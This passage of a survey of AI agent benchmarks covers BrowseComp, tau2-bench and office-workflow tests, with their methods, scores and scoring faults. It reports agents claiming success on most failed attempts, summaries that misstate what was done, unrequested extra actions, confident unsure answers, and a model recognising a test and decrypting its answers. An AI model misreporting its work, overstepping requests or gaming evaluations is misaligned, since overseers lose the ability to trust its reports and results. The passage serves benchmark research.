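Later models score far higher: Claude Opus 5 has a full-completion rate of 44.3% on Snorkel AI's *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard. The published failure analysis covers only the models tested at launch. To find out which weaknesses remain, researchers would have to read the newer models' runs step by step in the same way. For now, the closest evidence comes from other tests.

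Agents still seem to recover poorly from errors. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) classified agents' failures in business workflows carried out through tool calls. About 97% of GPT-6 Astra's failures and 96% of Claude Opus 5's involved a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search from which the agent didn't recover. Sometimes the agent carried on as if the action had worked. The share for the older o3-pro was 67%. In another 28% of its failures, o3-pro changed a record successfully but incorrectly, compared with about 2% for the newer models. Because these are shares of failures, a model that fails less often overall may still have fewer unrecovered errors.

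Newer agents also still skip checks, but this may explain less about why they fail than it seems to. *CUA-SWE* (2026), which tests software engineering on visual programs with models including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5, found gaps in checking in 82 of 84 sampled failures, but also in 36 of 41 sampled successes. A skipped check therefore can't account for a failure by itself, because the agent must also have made a mistake that the check would have caught.

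*OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of long workflows on several platforms, reports failures much like those reported when OSWorld 2.0 launched. Agents lose information as they move it between programs, or stop when the screen looks right but the work is incomplete. On OSWorld-Pro, Wang and colleagues found that in some runs Opus 5 spent more than 50 steps on irrelevant actions but still completed every subgoal.

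*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test of how agents handle information that changes midway through a task. Agents had to make a clinic booking using email, a calendar and a booking portal. After the agent had seen a session's location, the portal changed it without notice. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 attempts. It succeeded in two when the review page included a reminder to check and a link to the original record, and in 15 when the page displayed the current location.

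The same model, Opus 5, did much better at approving insurance claims. The agent has to subtract the deductible from the amount claimed and apply the policy's limit, which changes after the agent has read it. Opus 5 reread the policy without being prompted and got all ten claims right. Claude Sonnet 5 got one right, but nine when the approval page displayed the current policy.

These changes are harder to notice than the chat messages in OSWorld 2.0, and a clerk who had read the clinic's address a minute earlier might well book the wrong place too. Still, the results suggest that a newer model's ability to keep up with changes depends heavily on the task and on what the software displays. For the clinic booking, showing the agent the current address worked much better than telling it to check.

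## BrowseComp: finding hard-to-find facts on the web

Many OSWorld 2.0 tasks require the agent to find information that the instruction leaves out. BrowseComp tests only the ability to search for information on the open web. Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released it in April 2025. It has 1,266 questions with short factual answers, and each task ends when the agent states its answer.

### How the questions work

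The question writers, known as trainers, start from a fact and compose a question that leads back to it. Suppose a trainer reads that Edith Marlowe was the first curator of a small local museum. The trainer looks up a few more facts about her and writes:

> A museum opened in a disused railway station in the 1970s. Its first curator had earlier published a book about moths, and her brother played county cricket. What was her name?

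Marlowe and her museum are invented, but BrowseComp questions take this form. Each clue alone fits far too many people or places. Many old stations now house museums, and few of their websites name the first curator. But anyone who already has the name can confirm it in minutes from the museum's history page, a library catalogue and a cricket database.

An agent might begin with station museums and find no answer. A better approach is to list women who published books on moths before 1980 and check which of them later worked in a museum. Much of the difficulty is in noticing that the first approach is failing and choosing another. The agent also has to combine facts from pages that don't mention one another, which is why the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) treats BrowseComp as a test of reasoning as well as search.

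The trainers took several steps to keep the questions hard. Galileo (2026), a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, reports that the trainers ran five Google searches per question to check that the answer wasn't on the first page of results. They also revised questions that people solved more than 40% of the time. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), they confirmed that ChatGPT and an early version of Deep Research, OpenAI's research agent, couldn't find the answers. The answers also had to stay the same over time (InfoQ, 2025), so a question about current hotel prices wouldn't qualify.

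A trainer who works backwards from the answer knows that Marlowe fits every clue but can't easily rule out that someone else does too. An agent that found another curator with a moth book and a cricketing brother would score zero despite having a defensible answer.

Scoring is much simpler than in OSWorld 2.0. A model usually compares the agent's answer with the reference, because "Marlowe" and "Edith Marlowe" should both pass. An agent that admits it found nothing gets the same zero as one that names the wrong person. The difference matters in an office, where a colleague can follow up on an admission but may act on a wrong name. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of, though the finding isn't specific to BrowseComp.

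### People and models

Other trainers solved 29.2% of the questions, with up to two hours for each. At launch, GPT-4o with browsing scored 1.9% and Deep Research scored 51.5%, according to *BrowseComp*, a post on Sam Bent's blog.

The lowest of these figures partly reflect how the trainers chose the questions. They kept questions that GPT-4o had failed and rewrote those that people solved too often. An agent that scores above 29.2% therefore outperforms people on questions chosen partly because people fail them, which is a narrower achievement than being better at research.

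Models have since gone from answering half the questions to answering nine in ten. These are the scores that OpenAI published in September 2026, next to the same models' results on AutomationBench, which tests work across business applications:

| Model | BrowseComp | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 41.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | 18.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4% | 17.4% |

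The top three BrowseComp scores span 1.1 points, or about 14 questions, and each has a sampling error of about 0.8 points. The benchmark is close to saturation and can no longer rank these models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published the same month, has no BrowseComp section, although the company reported BrowseComp results for Opus 5 in July.

### Searching as part of office work

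An analyst checking a claim in a draft, or a buyer tracing a supplier's owner, does roughly the work BrowseComp tests. InfoQ mentions research assistance, policy summaries and fact-checking as uses that need this kind of persistence. Persistence also matters in work that isn't mainly searching. The agents tested at the launch of OSWorld 2.0, for example, often stopped before the work was done. An agent that gives up after a few searches is unlikely to get through a long expense claim, so a low BrowseComp score would be concerning.

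A high BrowseComp score is weak evidence that a model can sustain office workflows across applications. GPT-5.6 Sol answers 90% of BrowseComp questions but scores 18% on AutomationBench. GPT-6 Astra scores barely higher than Sol on BrowseComp but more than twice as high on AutomationBench.

A BrowseComp agent only has to read. It doesn't log in to an account, change a record or produce a document. Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* leaderboard contrasts the benchmark with others, such as WebArena, that require agents to act on websites. A BrowseComp agent can also open two hundred useless pages and leave nothing to clean up, whereas an agent that submits the wrong expense form creates work for the finance office.

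Every BrowseComp question has an answer that the clues help the agent recognise, but an office search may correctly find nothing. If a buyer asks whether any local supplier holds a certain safety certificate and none does, the agent can justify saying so only by showing that it looked in enough places.

Sometimes the buyer needs the full list of suppliers. DeepSearchQA tests this kind of search with 900 prompts that ask for complete lists. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a score of about 91% on a measure that penalises both missing and wrong items, so models can do more than find single facts. But much of the information an office needs changes from week to week, and much of it is in inboxes and shared folders that a web search doesn't reach.

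### What a larger budget buys

An agent that hasn't found Marlowe after an hour can keep looking, as long as somebody pays for it and the agent can keep track of what it has tried. Keeping track is difficult because web pages quickly fill the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can hold in working memory during a task. With context compaction, the model summarises its work at a set point and continues from the summary.

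In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 compacted its context at 50,000 tokens and could use up to 10 million tokens in total on a question. Most questions didn't need that many, but the larger limit helped substantially on very hard ones, and accuracy rose as Anthropic increased the limit from 1 million to 10 million. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing from a higher limit, perhaps because it couldn't make good use of the extra searches. When Anthropic compared models at the same average number of tokens, Opus 4.6 scored 20 points higher than Opus 4.5, so a good part of the progress comes from better models and some of the rest from higher token limits.

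Anthropic also tested a team of agents. A lead agent with no search tools divided the work among subagents, each with a separate context window. The team scored 86.6%, compared with 83.7% for the best single agent.

Parallel attempts suit BrowseComp because its answers are easy to check. If an agent has a 50% chance of finding the answer, and always recognises it once found, at least one of four independent attempts would succeed about 94% of the time. Real attempts are less independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes. The method is much harder to use on work that changes something. Four agents that each file the same expense claim produce four claims, so a company would have to give each agent a separate copy of the expense system or stop them all before they submit.

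The published scores come from settings chosen to produce high scores. Anthropic turned off the model's extended reasoning for BrowseComp because Opus 4.6 scored higher without it. OpenAI's table gives each model's best result across effort levels. This is a reasonable way to measure what a system can do, but a company using the same model on default settings with a spending limit may get worse results.

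The cost of searching has led researchers outside the large laboratories to use fewer questions. *BrowseMaster* (2025) reports results on a random sample of 200 questions because of limits on the search service. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* introduces a version with 120 questions, 60 for developing an agent and 60 for testing it. For a score near 50%, the sampling error is about 3.5 points with 200 questions and 6.5 points with 60, so a small lead in one of these papers could easily be due to chance.

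### Answers that leak onto the web

An agent taking BrowseComp can come across leaked answers while searching the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes answers appearing in academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues (public discussions attached to software projects). This contamination during a run can happen even if the model never saw the questions in training. In some cases, Opus 4.6 also recognised the test and decrypted its answers.

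Persistence makes the problem worse, since an agent that tries hundreds of searches has more chances to find a leaked answer. Using an answer that somebody had already posted would be sensible at work, but on a benchmark it gives the agent credit for a hard search it didn't do.

Anthropic rechecked its results with a better system for detecting such cases. For the best single agent, it found three more and marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For the team of agents, it found 11. The company blocked the leaks and reran those 11 questions. The team still answered eight correctly, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

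A quarter of a point is too small to change any conclusion about Opus 4.6. But it is a minimum, because a detection system catches only the leaks it can recognise, and the first version missed these. Developers also choose which sites to block. Anthropic published its list for Opus 5, and a laboratory with a shorter list would give its model an easier test.

### Searching a fixed collection

Live search results also change for reasons unrelated to the agent. If a score rises by three points between March and June, the model may have improved, or the search engine may have started to show a useful page. *CAFE* (2026), which presents a method for training search agents, says that live search is realistic but limits how well researchers can control and repeat a test.

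*BrowseComp-Plus*, by Chen, Ma and colleagues, replaces the live web with a fixed collection of documents. It has 830 questions and, according to *CORE* (2026), 100,195 web documents. Some contain human-verified evidence for an answer. Others are "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't support the answer. Because every agent searches the same documents, researchers can change either the model or the search tool and measure the effect.

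The model and the search tool both have large effects on the score. *BrowseComp-Plus* reports that with BM25, a standard tool that ranks documents by matching words, the open-source model Search-R1 answered 3.86% of the questions and GPT-5 answered 55.9%. GPT-5 reached 70.1%, with fewer searches, when it used Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a tool that compares the meaning of texts. On the live web, researchers could not have separated the search tool's 14-point gain from the model's own contribution.

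A fixed collection also makes small improvements easier to interpret. The *CAFE* training method, together with earlier rounds of training, raised a small model's score on BrowseComp-Plus from 4.4% to 7.7%, a gain of about 27 questions. On the live web, a change in the search engine might have produced the same gain.

Selecting the documents carefully can keep leaked answers out of the agent's search results, but it can't remove answers that a model learned in training. The main drawback is that the search is less realistic, because the agent has far fewer documents to search and the evidence is always among them. *CORE* therefore also uses a version with about 553 million documents, from a web collection that others built independently of the benchmark. That version includes a question only if automatic checks, a separate agent and human reviewers confirm that the collection supports every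 step of the reasoning.

These tests may be closer to a company's situation than live BrowseComp is, because a company's files are also a limited collection and it can usually choose the software that searches them. If an agent keeps failing to find last year's expense report, GPT-5's 14-point gain is a reason to try a better search tool before paying for a better model.

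## Tau2-bench: customer service under rules, tried repeatedly

Tau2-bench tests whether an agent can change a company's records correctly while following written rules and talking to a customer, who may want something the rules don't allow. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released the first version, tau-bench, in June 2024 and tau2-bench a year later.

### An agent, a rulebook and a simulated customer

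The original benchmark, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), uses two invented businesses, an online shop and an airline. The shop has 500 customers, 50 types of product and 1,000 orders. The agent can't open the database itself, so it has to call tools, which are small programs that do things like look up or cancel an order. There are 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, and the agent gets at most 30 actions per task, counting both tool calls and messages.

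The agent also receives a written policy. The software enforces some of the rules, for instance by rejecting a payment card that isn't in the customer's profile, but leaves the agent to apply the others. For example, the airline's booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters, so the agent has to work out the free allowance from the customer's membership level and cabin class.

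A second model plays the customer, following a brief that the agent never sees. When the conversation ends, a script compares the database with the one correct final state. The script also searches the agent's messages for any information the customer needed. In one task, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but the rules allow only the return or the exchange, not both. The agent passes if it returns the bottle to the right card, changes nothing else, and mentions both $54.04 and $41.64, the amounts she would save under the two options.

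This method works only if each task has a single correct outcome, so the team wrote the briefs to settle every choice that could affect the database. They also ran each shop task more than 40 times and checked the tasks that agents rarely passed for ambiguities.

### A request that the rules forbid

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the brief for another shop customer, Ivan Hernandez. He starts by asking when an order will arrive. If it hasn't shipped, he wants to remove the air purifier from it. If he can't, he wants to cancel the whole order and get the refund on a gift card. If he can't do that either, he wants to keep the order.

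The policy requires the agent to first identify Ivan by his email address, which he doesn't remember, or by his name and zip code. The agent then looks up the order. Suppose it is still pending. The agent may change a pending order's address, payment method or product options, but nothing else, so it has to refuse to remove the purifier. It may cancel the whole order, but the refund has to go to the original payment method. If Ivan paid by credit card, the agent also has to refuse to put the refund on a gift card. Ivan then keeps the order, so the correct final database is the same as the initial one.

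An overeager agent could cancel the order as soon as Ivan suggests it, before explaining where the refund would go. The policy therefore requires the agent to list the details of any change and get an explicit yes before making it.

Customers can switch the payment for a pending order to a gift card with enough money on it, so an agent may also be able to get around the refund rule by suggesting they do this before cancelling. It is debatable whether the gift card would then count as the original payment method.

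### Customers with tools of their own

The simulated shop and airline customers can only talk. Tau2-bench added a phone company whose customers also have to check and change things on their phones. The customer has 30 tools for this, and the agent has 13 for the company's records. The agent can't see the phone, so it has to rely on the customer's description.

In one task, John Smith's phone shows "No Service" because the test has switched on airplane mode and dislodged the SIM card. In the run that the paper reproduces, the agent finds the account and asks John to check the phone's connection. He reports that airplane mode is on and turns it off when asked, but there is still no signal. The agent then asks about the SIM card and has John take it out and put it back, which restores the signal. The script checks only that the phone is connected.

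Barres and colleagues combined small faults like these into 2,285 tasks and selected 114 for the benchmark. They also ran the tasks with the agent controlling the phone directly, to find out how much of the difficulty came from guiding the customer. This raised GPT-4.1's success rate by 18 points and o4-mini's by 25. Agents also did better with a customer described as a patient 41-year-old office administrator than with an anxious retired librarian.

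These models are old, but the situation is common in offices. An agent preparing a contract may need a colleague to approve a clause or export a file from a system the agent can't open. The agent has to explain the request clearly enough for the colleague to carry it out.

### Measuring consistency with pass^k

A company that handles thousands of refunds needs an agent that gets the same request right every time. Yao and colleagues proposed measuring this with pass^k, the probability that k independent attempts all succeed.

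Suppose a tester runs a task n times and c of the attempts succeed. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of the n attempts, and C(c, k) of those choices contain only successes. Dividing the second number by the first gives the share of possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded. The estimate for the whole benchmark is the average over all tasks:

pass^k = average of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

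Here are two invented agents that each attempt four tasks eight times. The task columns give the number of successes:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average success | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Agent B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 75% | 21% | 100% |

For Agent B, C(6, 4) is 15 and C(8, 4) is 70, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%, on every task. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power would give 32%, but this method tends to overestimate pass^4 when there are only a few attempts.

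A company could leave only Agent A to work unsupervised, and only on the first three tasks.

The last column shows pass@k, a measure confusingly similar in name, which is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Its estimate is 1 minus the average of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). Agent B fails each task only twice, so any four attempts include a success. Pass@k suits work like BrowseComp, where answers are easy to check, but it's a poor measure for refunds.

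### Scores from 2024 to 2026

In the first experiments, the best agent, GPT-4o, completed 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 in the shop was below 25%.

Yao and colleagues also tested how much GPT-4o relied on the policy by removing it from the instructions. The airline score fell by 22.4 points, from 33.2% to 10.8%, but the shop score fell by only 4.4 points. Most of the shop's rules are close to common sense, so a good shop score was weak evidence that the agent could follow unfamiliar rules.

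Scores are now far higher. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, ran recent models on the English tasks three times each, after correcting a scoring error described below. These are some of their averages:

| Model | Airline | Shop | Phone company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 86.7% | 88.9% | 98.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 87.3% | 80.7% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.3% | 81.3% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 80.0% | 82.5% | 88.9% |

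Claude Fable 5 took only the team's Japanese version, where it scored 90.7%, 84.5% and 99.4%.

The phone-company tasks are saturated. The top score in Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, an independent ranking, is 99.1%, or one failure in 114 tasks. A small model, JT-35B-Flash, shares first place.

Sierra responded in March 2026 with a harder set of tasks in a new banking domain, which is part of the current version of the benchmark, tau3-bench. Harbor's *tau3-bench* lists 375 tasks across the four domains. In the older domains the agent is given the whole policy, but in banking it has to search 698 documents for the rules. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, the average task draws on 18.6 documents and needs 9.5 tool calls. In one example, the customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit, and the agent has to discover that the two policies interact and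 that the order in which it handles the requests matters.

The best model at launch, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the banking tasks. Even when Sierra gave agents the relevant documents, the best score was only about 40%, so applying the rules was much of the difficulty. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4%, and Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3% in early December 2026. Some of the rise may come from differences in how the two organisations ran the test.

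Sierra found that weaker agents tended to search once at the start, while stronger ones searched again when the customer mentioned something new. Many models also took the right actions but added others that nobody had asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute in addition to ordering a replacement card. An office would have to find and undo these extra actions.

### Which results include repeated attempts

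Many published scores are still a single average. Sierra complains that developers often publish results without the prompts, settings or computing budget used to produce them. It now marks a result as verified on its leaderboard only if the submission includes complete recordings of the conversations.

Sierra reports that pass^4 for banking rose from 9.3% for GPT-5.2 to 20.6% for GPT-5.5. If all the tasks were equally hard for GPT-5.5, its 37.4% average would imply a pass^4 of only about 2%. The model is therefore more like Agent A than Agent B. It usually gets one group of tasks right and a larger group wrong.

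Microsoft's researchers made more attempts on a related benchmark of 507 business workflows. *One Success Isn't Reliability* reports that Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts and had a pass^20 of 47.5%. The figures for Kimi K3 were 57.4% and 17.6%. The gap between the two models was nine points on single attempts and 30 points on pass^20, so a buyer who looked only at average success would have seriously underestimated the difference in reliability.

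A Princeton University leaderboard, *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, gives agents a separate score for how often repeated attempts have the same outcome. Two agents with similar accuracy, 83.1% and 80.8%, score 0.77 and 0.65 for consistency. An agent with 32.1% accuracy scores 0.69, because repeated failures also count as consistent. Pass^k doesn't reward repeated failures, since it counts only successes.

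### Faults in the tasks and the scoring

When an agent should refuse a request, as with Ivan's order, doing nothing leaves the database in the correct state. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing would pass 38% of the original airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. Its airline pass^k would be 38% for any k, since it does the same thing every time. GPT-4o's original airline score was below 38%. The phone-company tasks mostly avoid this fault because Barres and colleagues checked that each problem persists until someone fixes it.

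Some of the official solutions were wrong. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shop task whose official solution exchanges an item for an identical one, which the policy forbids. In an airline task, the official solution gives the customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only after the agent changes or cancels the booking, and the customer wanted neither. An agent that followed the rules would have failed both tasks.

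Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in the grading or specification of 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, and Princeton now also runs a version with only the other 26. Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon released a corrected set of airline and retail tasks. According to Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, the benchmark's current version includes many of Amazon's corrections and several from Anthropic.

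Yano and colleagues still found that about 10% of the airline and shop tasks were invalid. In some, the customer has several payment cards and the brief doesn't specify which one to use, so the agent has to guess. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28% of its attempts at six faulty airline tasks in English and 78% of its attempts at the repaired versions in Japanese. Faulty tasks may therefore account for part of the gap between a score of 87% and a perfect score.

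The simulated customer makes mistakes too. Barres and colleagues had people review conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the customer and the agent. The customer made errors in 47% of the airline conversations, 40% of the shop conversations and 16% of the phone-company conversations. Most were harmless, but 13%, 12% and 6% of the conversations, respectively, contained an error that made success impossible.

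Such errors distort pass^k more than average success. If the simulated customer causes 13% of airline conversations to fail at random, a perfect agent would score 87% on average but have a pass^4 of only about 57%. Some of the inconsistency that testers attribute to agents may therefore come from the simulator. Newer models may play the customer better, but testers should still read a sample of failures before blaming the agent.

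The scoring error that Yano and colleagues corrected had greatly inflated the scores of weak models. If an agent kept sending empty or malformed replies, the software treated this as a technical fault and left the attempt out of the average. One small model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 93.3% on the airline tasks under this rule. When the team counted those attempts as failures, it scored 28.7%. Strong models rarely send such replies, so their scores changed much less.

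Some results also show signs of contamination. Princeton removed one agent from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the agent's worked examples included tasks from the test. Models may also have memorized the public airline and shop policies during training. When Sierra's researchers reused these domains in a later benchmark, they replaced every policy value to prevent models from relying on memory.

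Finally, the database check doesn't cover everything in the policy. An agent could return Mei's water bottle without asking her to confirm and still pass. A company could try to catch this by having a model read the conversations, especially since real customer requests have no answer key. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared such a judge with the official scoring on 2,160 tau2-bench conversations, and the two agreed on only 56.2%. In 11 conversations, the agent made a forbidden change to the database. The judge passed at least ten of these, and a stronger judge passed six. A simple rule caught all 11 by checking whether the database had changed when it shouldn't have.

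### How much of this carries over to office work

Much office work involves acting on a request, within rules, in a system of record. A payroll clerk asked to backdate a raise is in much the same position as the agent dealing with Ivan, and a model that often breaks the airline's baggage rules probably shouldn't be approving expenses. Tau2-bench is better evidence about this part of the job than OSWorld or BrowseComp, because refusing is often the correct response and testers can easily repeat the same request.

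Results on the benchmark also suggest that companies should focus their checks on actions that change data. Cuadron and colleagues compared agents' actions with those in correct solutions. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing action that changed the database cut the odds of success by 96%, while each extra or missing lookup cut them by 19%. This difference is partly a result of the scoring, since a lookup can't alter the database, but a lookup can't alter a real booking system either. Only about one action in six changed the database, so asking a person to confirm just those actions would take far less time than supervising the whole conversation.

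A high score is much weaker evidence that an agent can carry a workflow through several applications. The agent calls named tools instead of finding buttons on a screen, and it doesn't produce a spreadsheet or document that someone else has to use. The original tasks end within 30 actions, while the expense claim in OSWorld 2.0 took 493 steps. Success usually falls as tasks get longer.

In the three older domains, the agent also starts with a complete set of rules, whereas office rules are usually spread across handbooks, old emails and employees' memories. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested this harder situation by asking AI systems to build a customer-service agent from a business's scattered records and conversations with a simulated client. The best system, Claude Opus 5 working in Claude Code, built agents that passed 23.9% of the test conversations, compared with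 82.2% for agents designed by experts. The AI systems searched the records by keyword when they needed to read them properly, and they asked the client almost nothing.

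## Benchmarks of office work across business applications

Office workflows often run through several systems, such as the accounts, the customer list, a calendar and a shared folder. Seven benchmarks come closer to this kind of work than tau2-bench, in which a customer-service agent changes records in one company's database.

The two oldest benchmarks, WebArena and WorkArena, mostly keep each task within one web system. WebArena has working copies of websites, including an online shop and GitLab, where software teams store their code. WorkArena uses ServiceNow, a platform on which companies handle internal requests such as ordering a laptop. TheAgentCompany simulates a small software firm and lets the agent message its staff.

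The newer tests are broader. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann et al., 2026) sets tasks from banking, consulting and law that draw on the files of a larger project. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) and *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) spread each task over several business applications. The SaaS-Bench agent works in a web browser, while the AutomationBench agent sends commands directly to the software. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han et al., 2026) collects projects that experts in 55 professional subfields had already completed.

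| Test | Builder | Tasks | Interface | Basis for success | Launch result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Carnegie Mellon | 812 | Browser | Answer, web address or site data | 14.4% (GPT-4, July 2023) | 84.6% on adapted GitLab tasks (Gemini 3.1 Pro, April 2026) |
| WorkArena | ServiceNow | 330 in a 2026 adaptation | Browser | ServiceNow records | – | 77.6% on adapted tasks (Claude Opus 4.6, April 2026) |
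| TheAgentCompany | Carnegie Mellon | 175 | Browser, code and chat | All checkpoints | 24.0% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, December 2024) | 30.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025) |
| APEX-Agents | Mercor | 480 | Tools for files, email and chat | All expert criteria, judged by a model | 24.0% (Gemini 3 Flash, January 2026) | – |
| AutomationBench | Zapier | 600 public, over 600 private | Direct commands | Final data in every application | 9.9% (Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026) | 41.4% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
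| SaaS-Bench | UniPat AI and Peking University | 106 | Browser | All checkpoints | 3.8% (Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, May 2026) | – |
| Agents' Last Exam | Group led by UC Berkeley | 1,167 ready, about 150 of them public | Desktop, command line and code | Full credit, mostly from scripts | 24.0% (Codex with GPT-5.5, June 2026) | – |

Three of the launch results are 24.0%, but the tasks have little in common, so the match is a coincidence. Launch results go out of date quickly. The best AutomationBench score more than quadrupled in five months, although some of the rise could come from changes to the test, which had reached version 1.0.6 when *AssetForge* (2026) used it in October. The rows without a later result are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do.

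According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), GPT-4 completed 14% of WebArena's tasks, compared with 78% for people, and OpenAI's first browser agent later reached 58.1%. The audit in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* found that the checker was wrong in five of 23 recorded WebArena failures, but found no errors in 24 WorkArena failures.

### Simulated companies

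TheAgentCompany consists of internal websites for code, files, project plans and chat. Language models play the agent's colleagues, some of whom have information that isn't in any file. The agent has to work out whom to contact, ask a useful question and act on the answer. Early agents were poor at this. In one reported run, the agent couldn't find the colleague it needed in the chat program, so it gave another user that colleague's name. In another, a colleague told the agent whom to introduce itself to next, but the agent ended the task without doing so.

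*The Agent's First Day* (2026) comes closer to an ordinary working day. Its agent plays a corporate intern who attends meetings and reviews data, with several tasks running at once under time limits.

SaaS-Bench uses more realistic software but has no simulated colleagues. Shi et al. installed 23 open-source business applications, including programs for accounting, human resources and customer records, and filled them with public and invented data. A model drafted the tasks, and experts revised them and carried them out. Of the 106 tasks, 99 need at least two applications, and most take an agent more than 100 steps. The agent gets the applications' web addresses and passwords, but it can't open the databases or run its own code on the pages.

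In one task, the agent has to add a client called Arcturus Digital to a customer database, enter its invoices and a payment in the accounting program BigCapital, and set up an event for it.

BigCapital treats people and companies as different types of customer. Claude Opus 4.6 entered both Elena Vasquez and Arcturus Digital on the customer form, struggled with a required menu for twelve steps, and chose "Elena Vasquez" as the display name. BigCapital therefore created a personal customer. The agent attached two invoices, a payment and a journal entry to her record. When it checked the balances, the report showed "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" owing the expected $55,000, and the agent concluded that the accounts were finished.

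The scoring script searched for a customer named Arcturus Digital and found none. The agent lost 10 of the task's 33 points for this mistake, and other errors reduced its score to 8. Six of the nine models listed for this task failed to create the company customer, and none completed the task.

The deduction is arguably harsh, because an accountant who knew about the mistake could probably correct the customer record. But the invoices name the wrong customer, and the balance report gave the agent no sign of an error. To avoid the mistake, the agent needed to know that accounting programs make this distinction, which is a different skill from navigating the interface.

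The same model did better on an expense claim for $10,350, with a partial score of 0.80. It dated a bill 19 March instead of 20 March, noticed the error and opened the bill to correct it, but then moved on to the payment without checking whether the correction had worked. The bill still had the wrong date, although the model's closing summary gave the date as 20 March.

A one-day error in bookkeeping rarely matters unless it moves a cost into another accounting period, while paying the wrong person is serious, but both count equally as failures under the full-completion rate. *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of 406 professional tasks, addresses this by separating failures that make the work unusable from less severe ones.

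The most common reason for a failed checkpoint across SaaS-Bench was a missing record, file or ticket, rather than a wrong value. Some of the missing items may have existed under another name, as the Arcturus account did, but Shi and colleagues conclude that agents often never reached or attempted the necessary operation. These omissions also help explain why Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 43.9% but completed only four tasks.

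### Professional projects in shared files

Mercor, which runs a marketplace for expert workers, based APEX-Agents on 33 imaginary projects. For each project, a team of professionals took roles such as partner and analyst and worked for five to ten days. One expert played the customer. The team exchanged emails, built spreadsheets and wrote reports, producing an average of 166 files per project. In one project, consultants help a wellness company decide which foreign markets to enter.

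The agent receives a single request and has to find what it needs in the project's files, email and chat. One of the shortest requests is for a company's price-to-earnings ratio. The agent has to divide the share price implied by a valuation model by the diluted earnings per share in financial statements with a particular date. The arithmetic is trivial, but an agent that uses the current market price, or earnings from another set of statements, will produce a believable but wrong ratio.

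Most tasks are longer. Experts who hadn't written or reviewed the tasks attempted 96 of them from scratch and took 1.37 hours on average. They found minor problems in about 10% of those tasks. The team corrected these, then fixed similar problems in the rest of the benchmark.

Each task has about four criteria, which experts wrote and limited to what the answer must contain. A model judges whether the agent's output meets each one. In a sample of 747 judgments, the model agreed with human experts 98.5% of the time.

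Vidgen and colleagues ran every task eight times. The leading model, Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded on 24.0% of attempts. It succeeded every time on 13.4% of the tasks and at least once on 36.7%. On the roughly 23% of tasks where it succeeded only some of the time, it did so in a little under half of its attempts.

The benchmark provides less evidence about producing finished documents. Only 58 of the 480 tasks require the agent to create or edit a file, while the other 422 end with a message, sometimes containing just one number. The top three models scored about five to seven points lower when the task required a file. The 24% doesn't mean that an agent could do about a quarter of a junior banker's job, because the task writers could test drafts on leading models and make the tasks harder. The core activities on which Mercor based the tasks also took up only 47% of working time in its survey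 of 227 professionals.

### Hidden rules and specialist knowledge

AutomationBench puts more weight on company rules. In one task, a Zoom meeting and a calendar event overlap. The agent has to look up the priority policy in a spreadsheet, mark the less important meeting as rescheduled and post a summary with both IDs in the team chat. It also has to check the inbox for emails that override the policy.

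Zapier, which sells software that connects business applications, modelled the tasks on workflows its customers had found difficult to automate. It then made the tasks harder by adding irrelevant records, misleadingly similar names and rules that override other rules. On a separate set of simple workflows without these complications, even the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 97%. The low scores at launch are therefore due far more to the complications than to any difficulty with the basic commands.

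Agents often searched in the wrong place and gave up, or handled only part of a list but reported that they had finished. Opus 4.7 reported success in 72% of its failed attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%.

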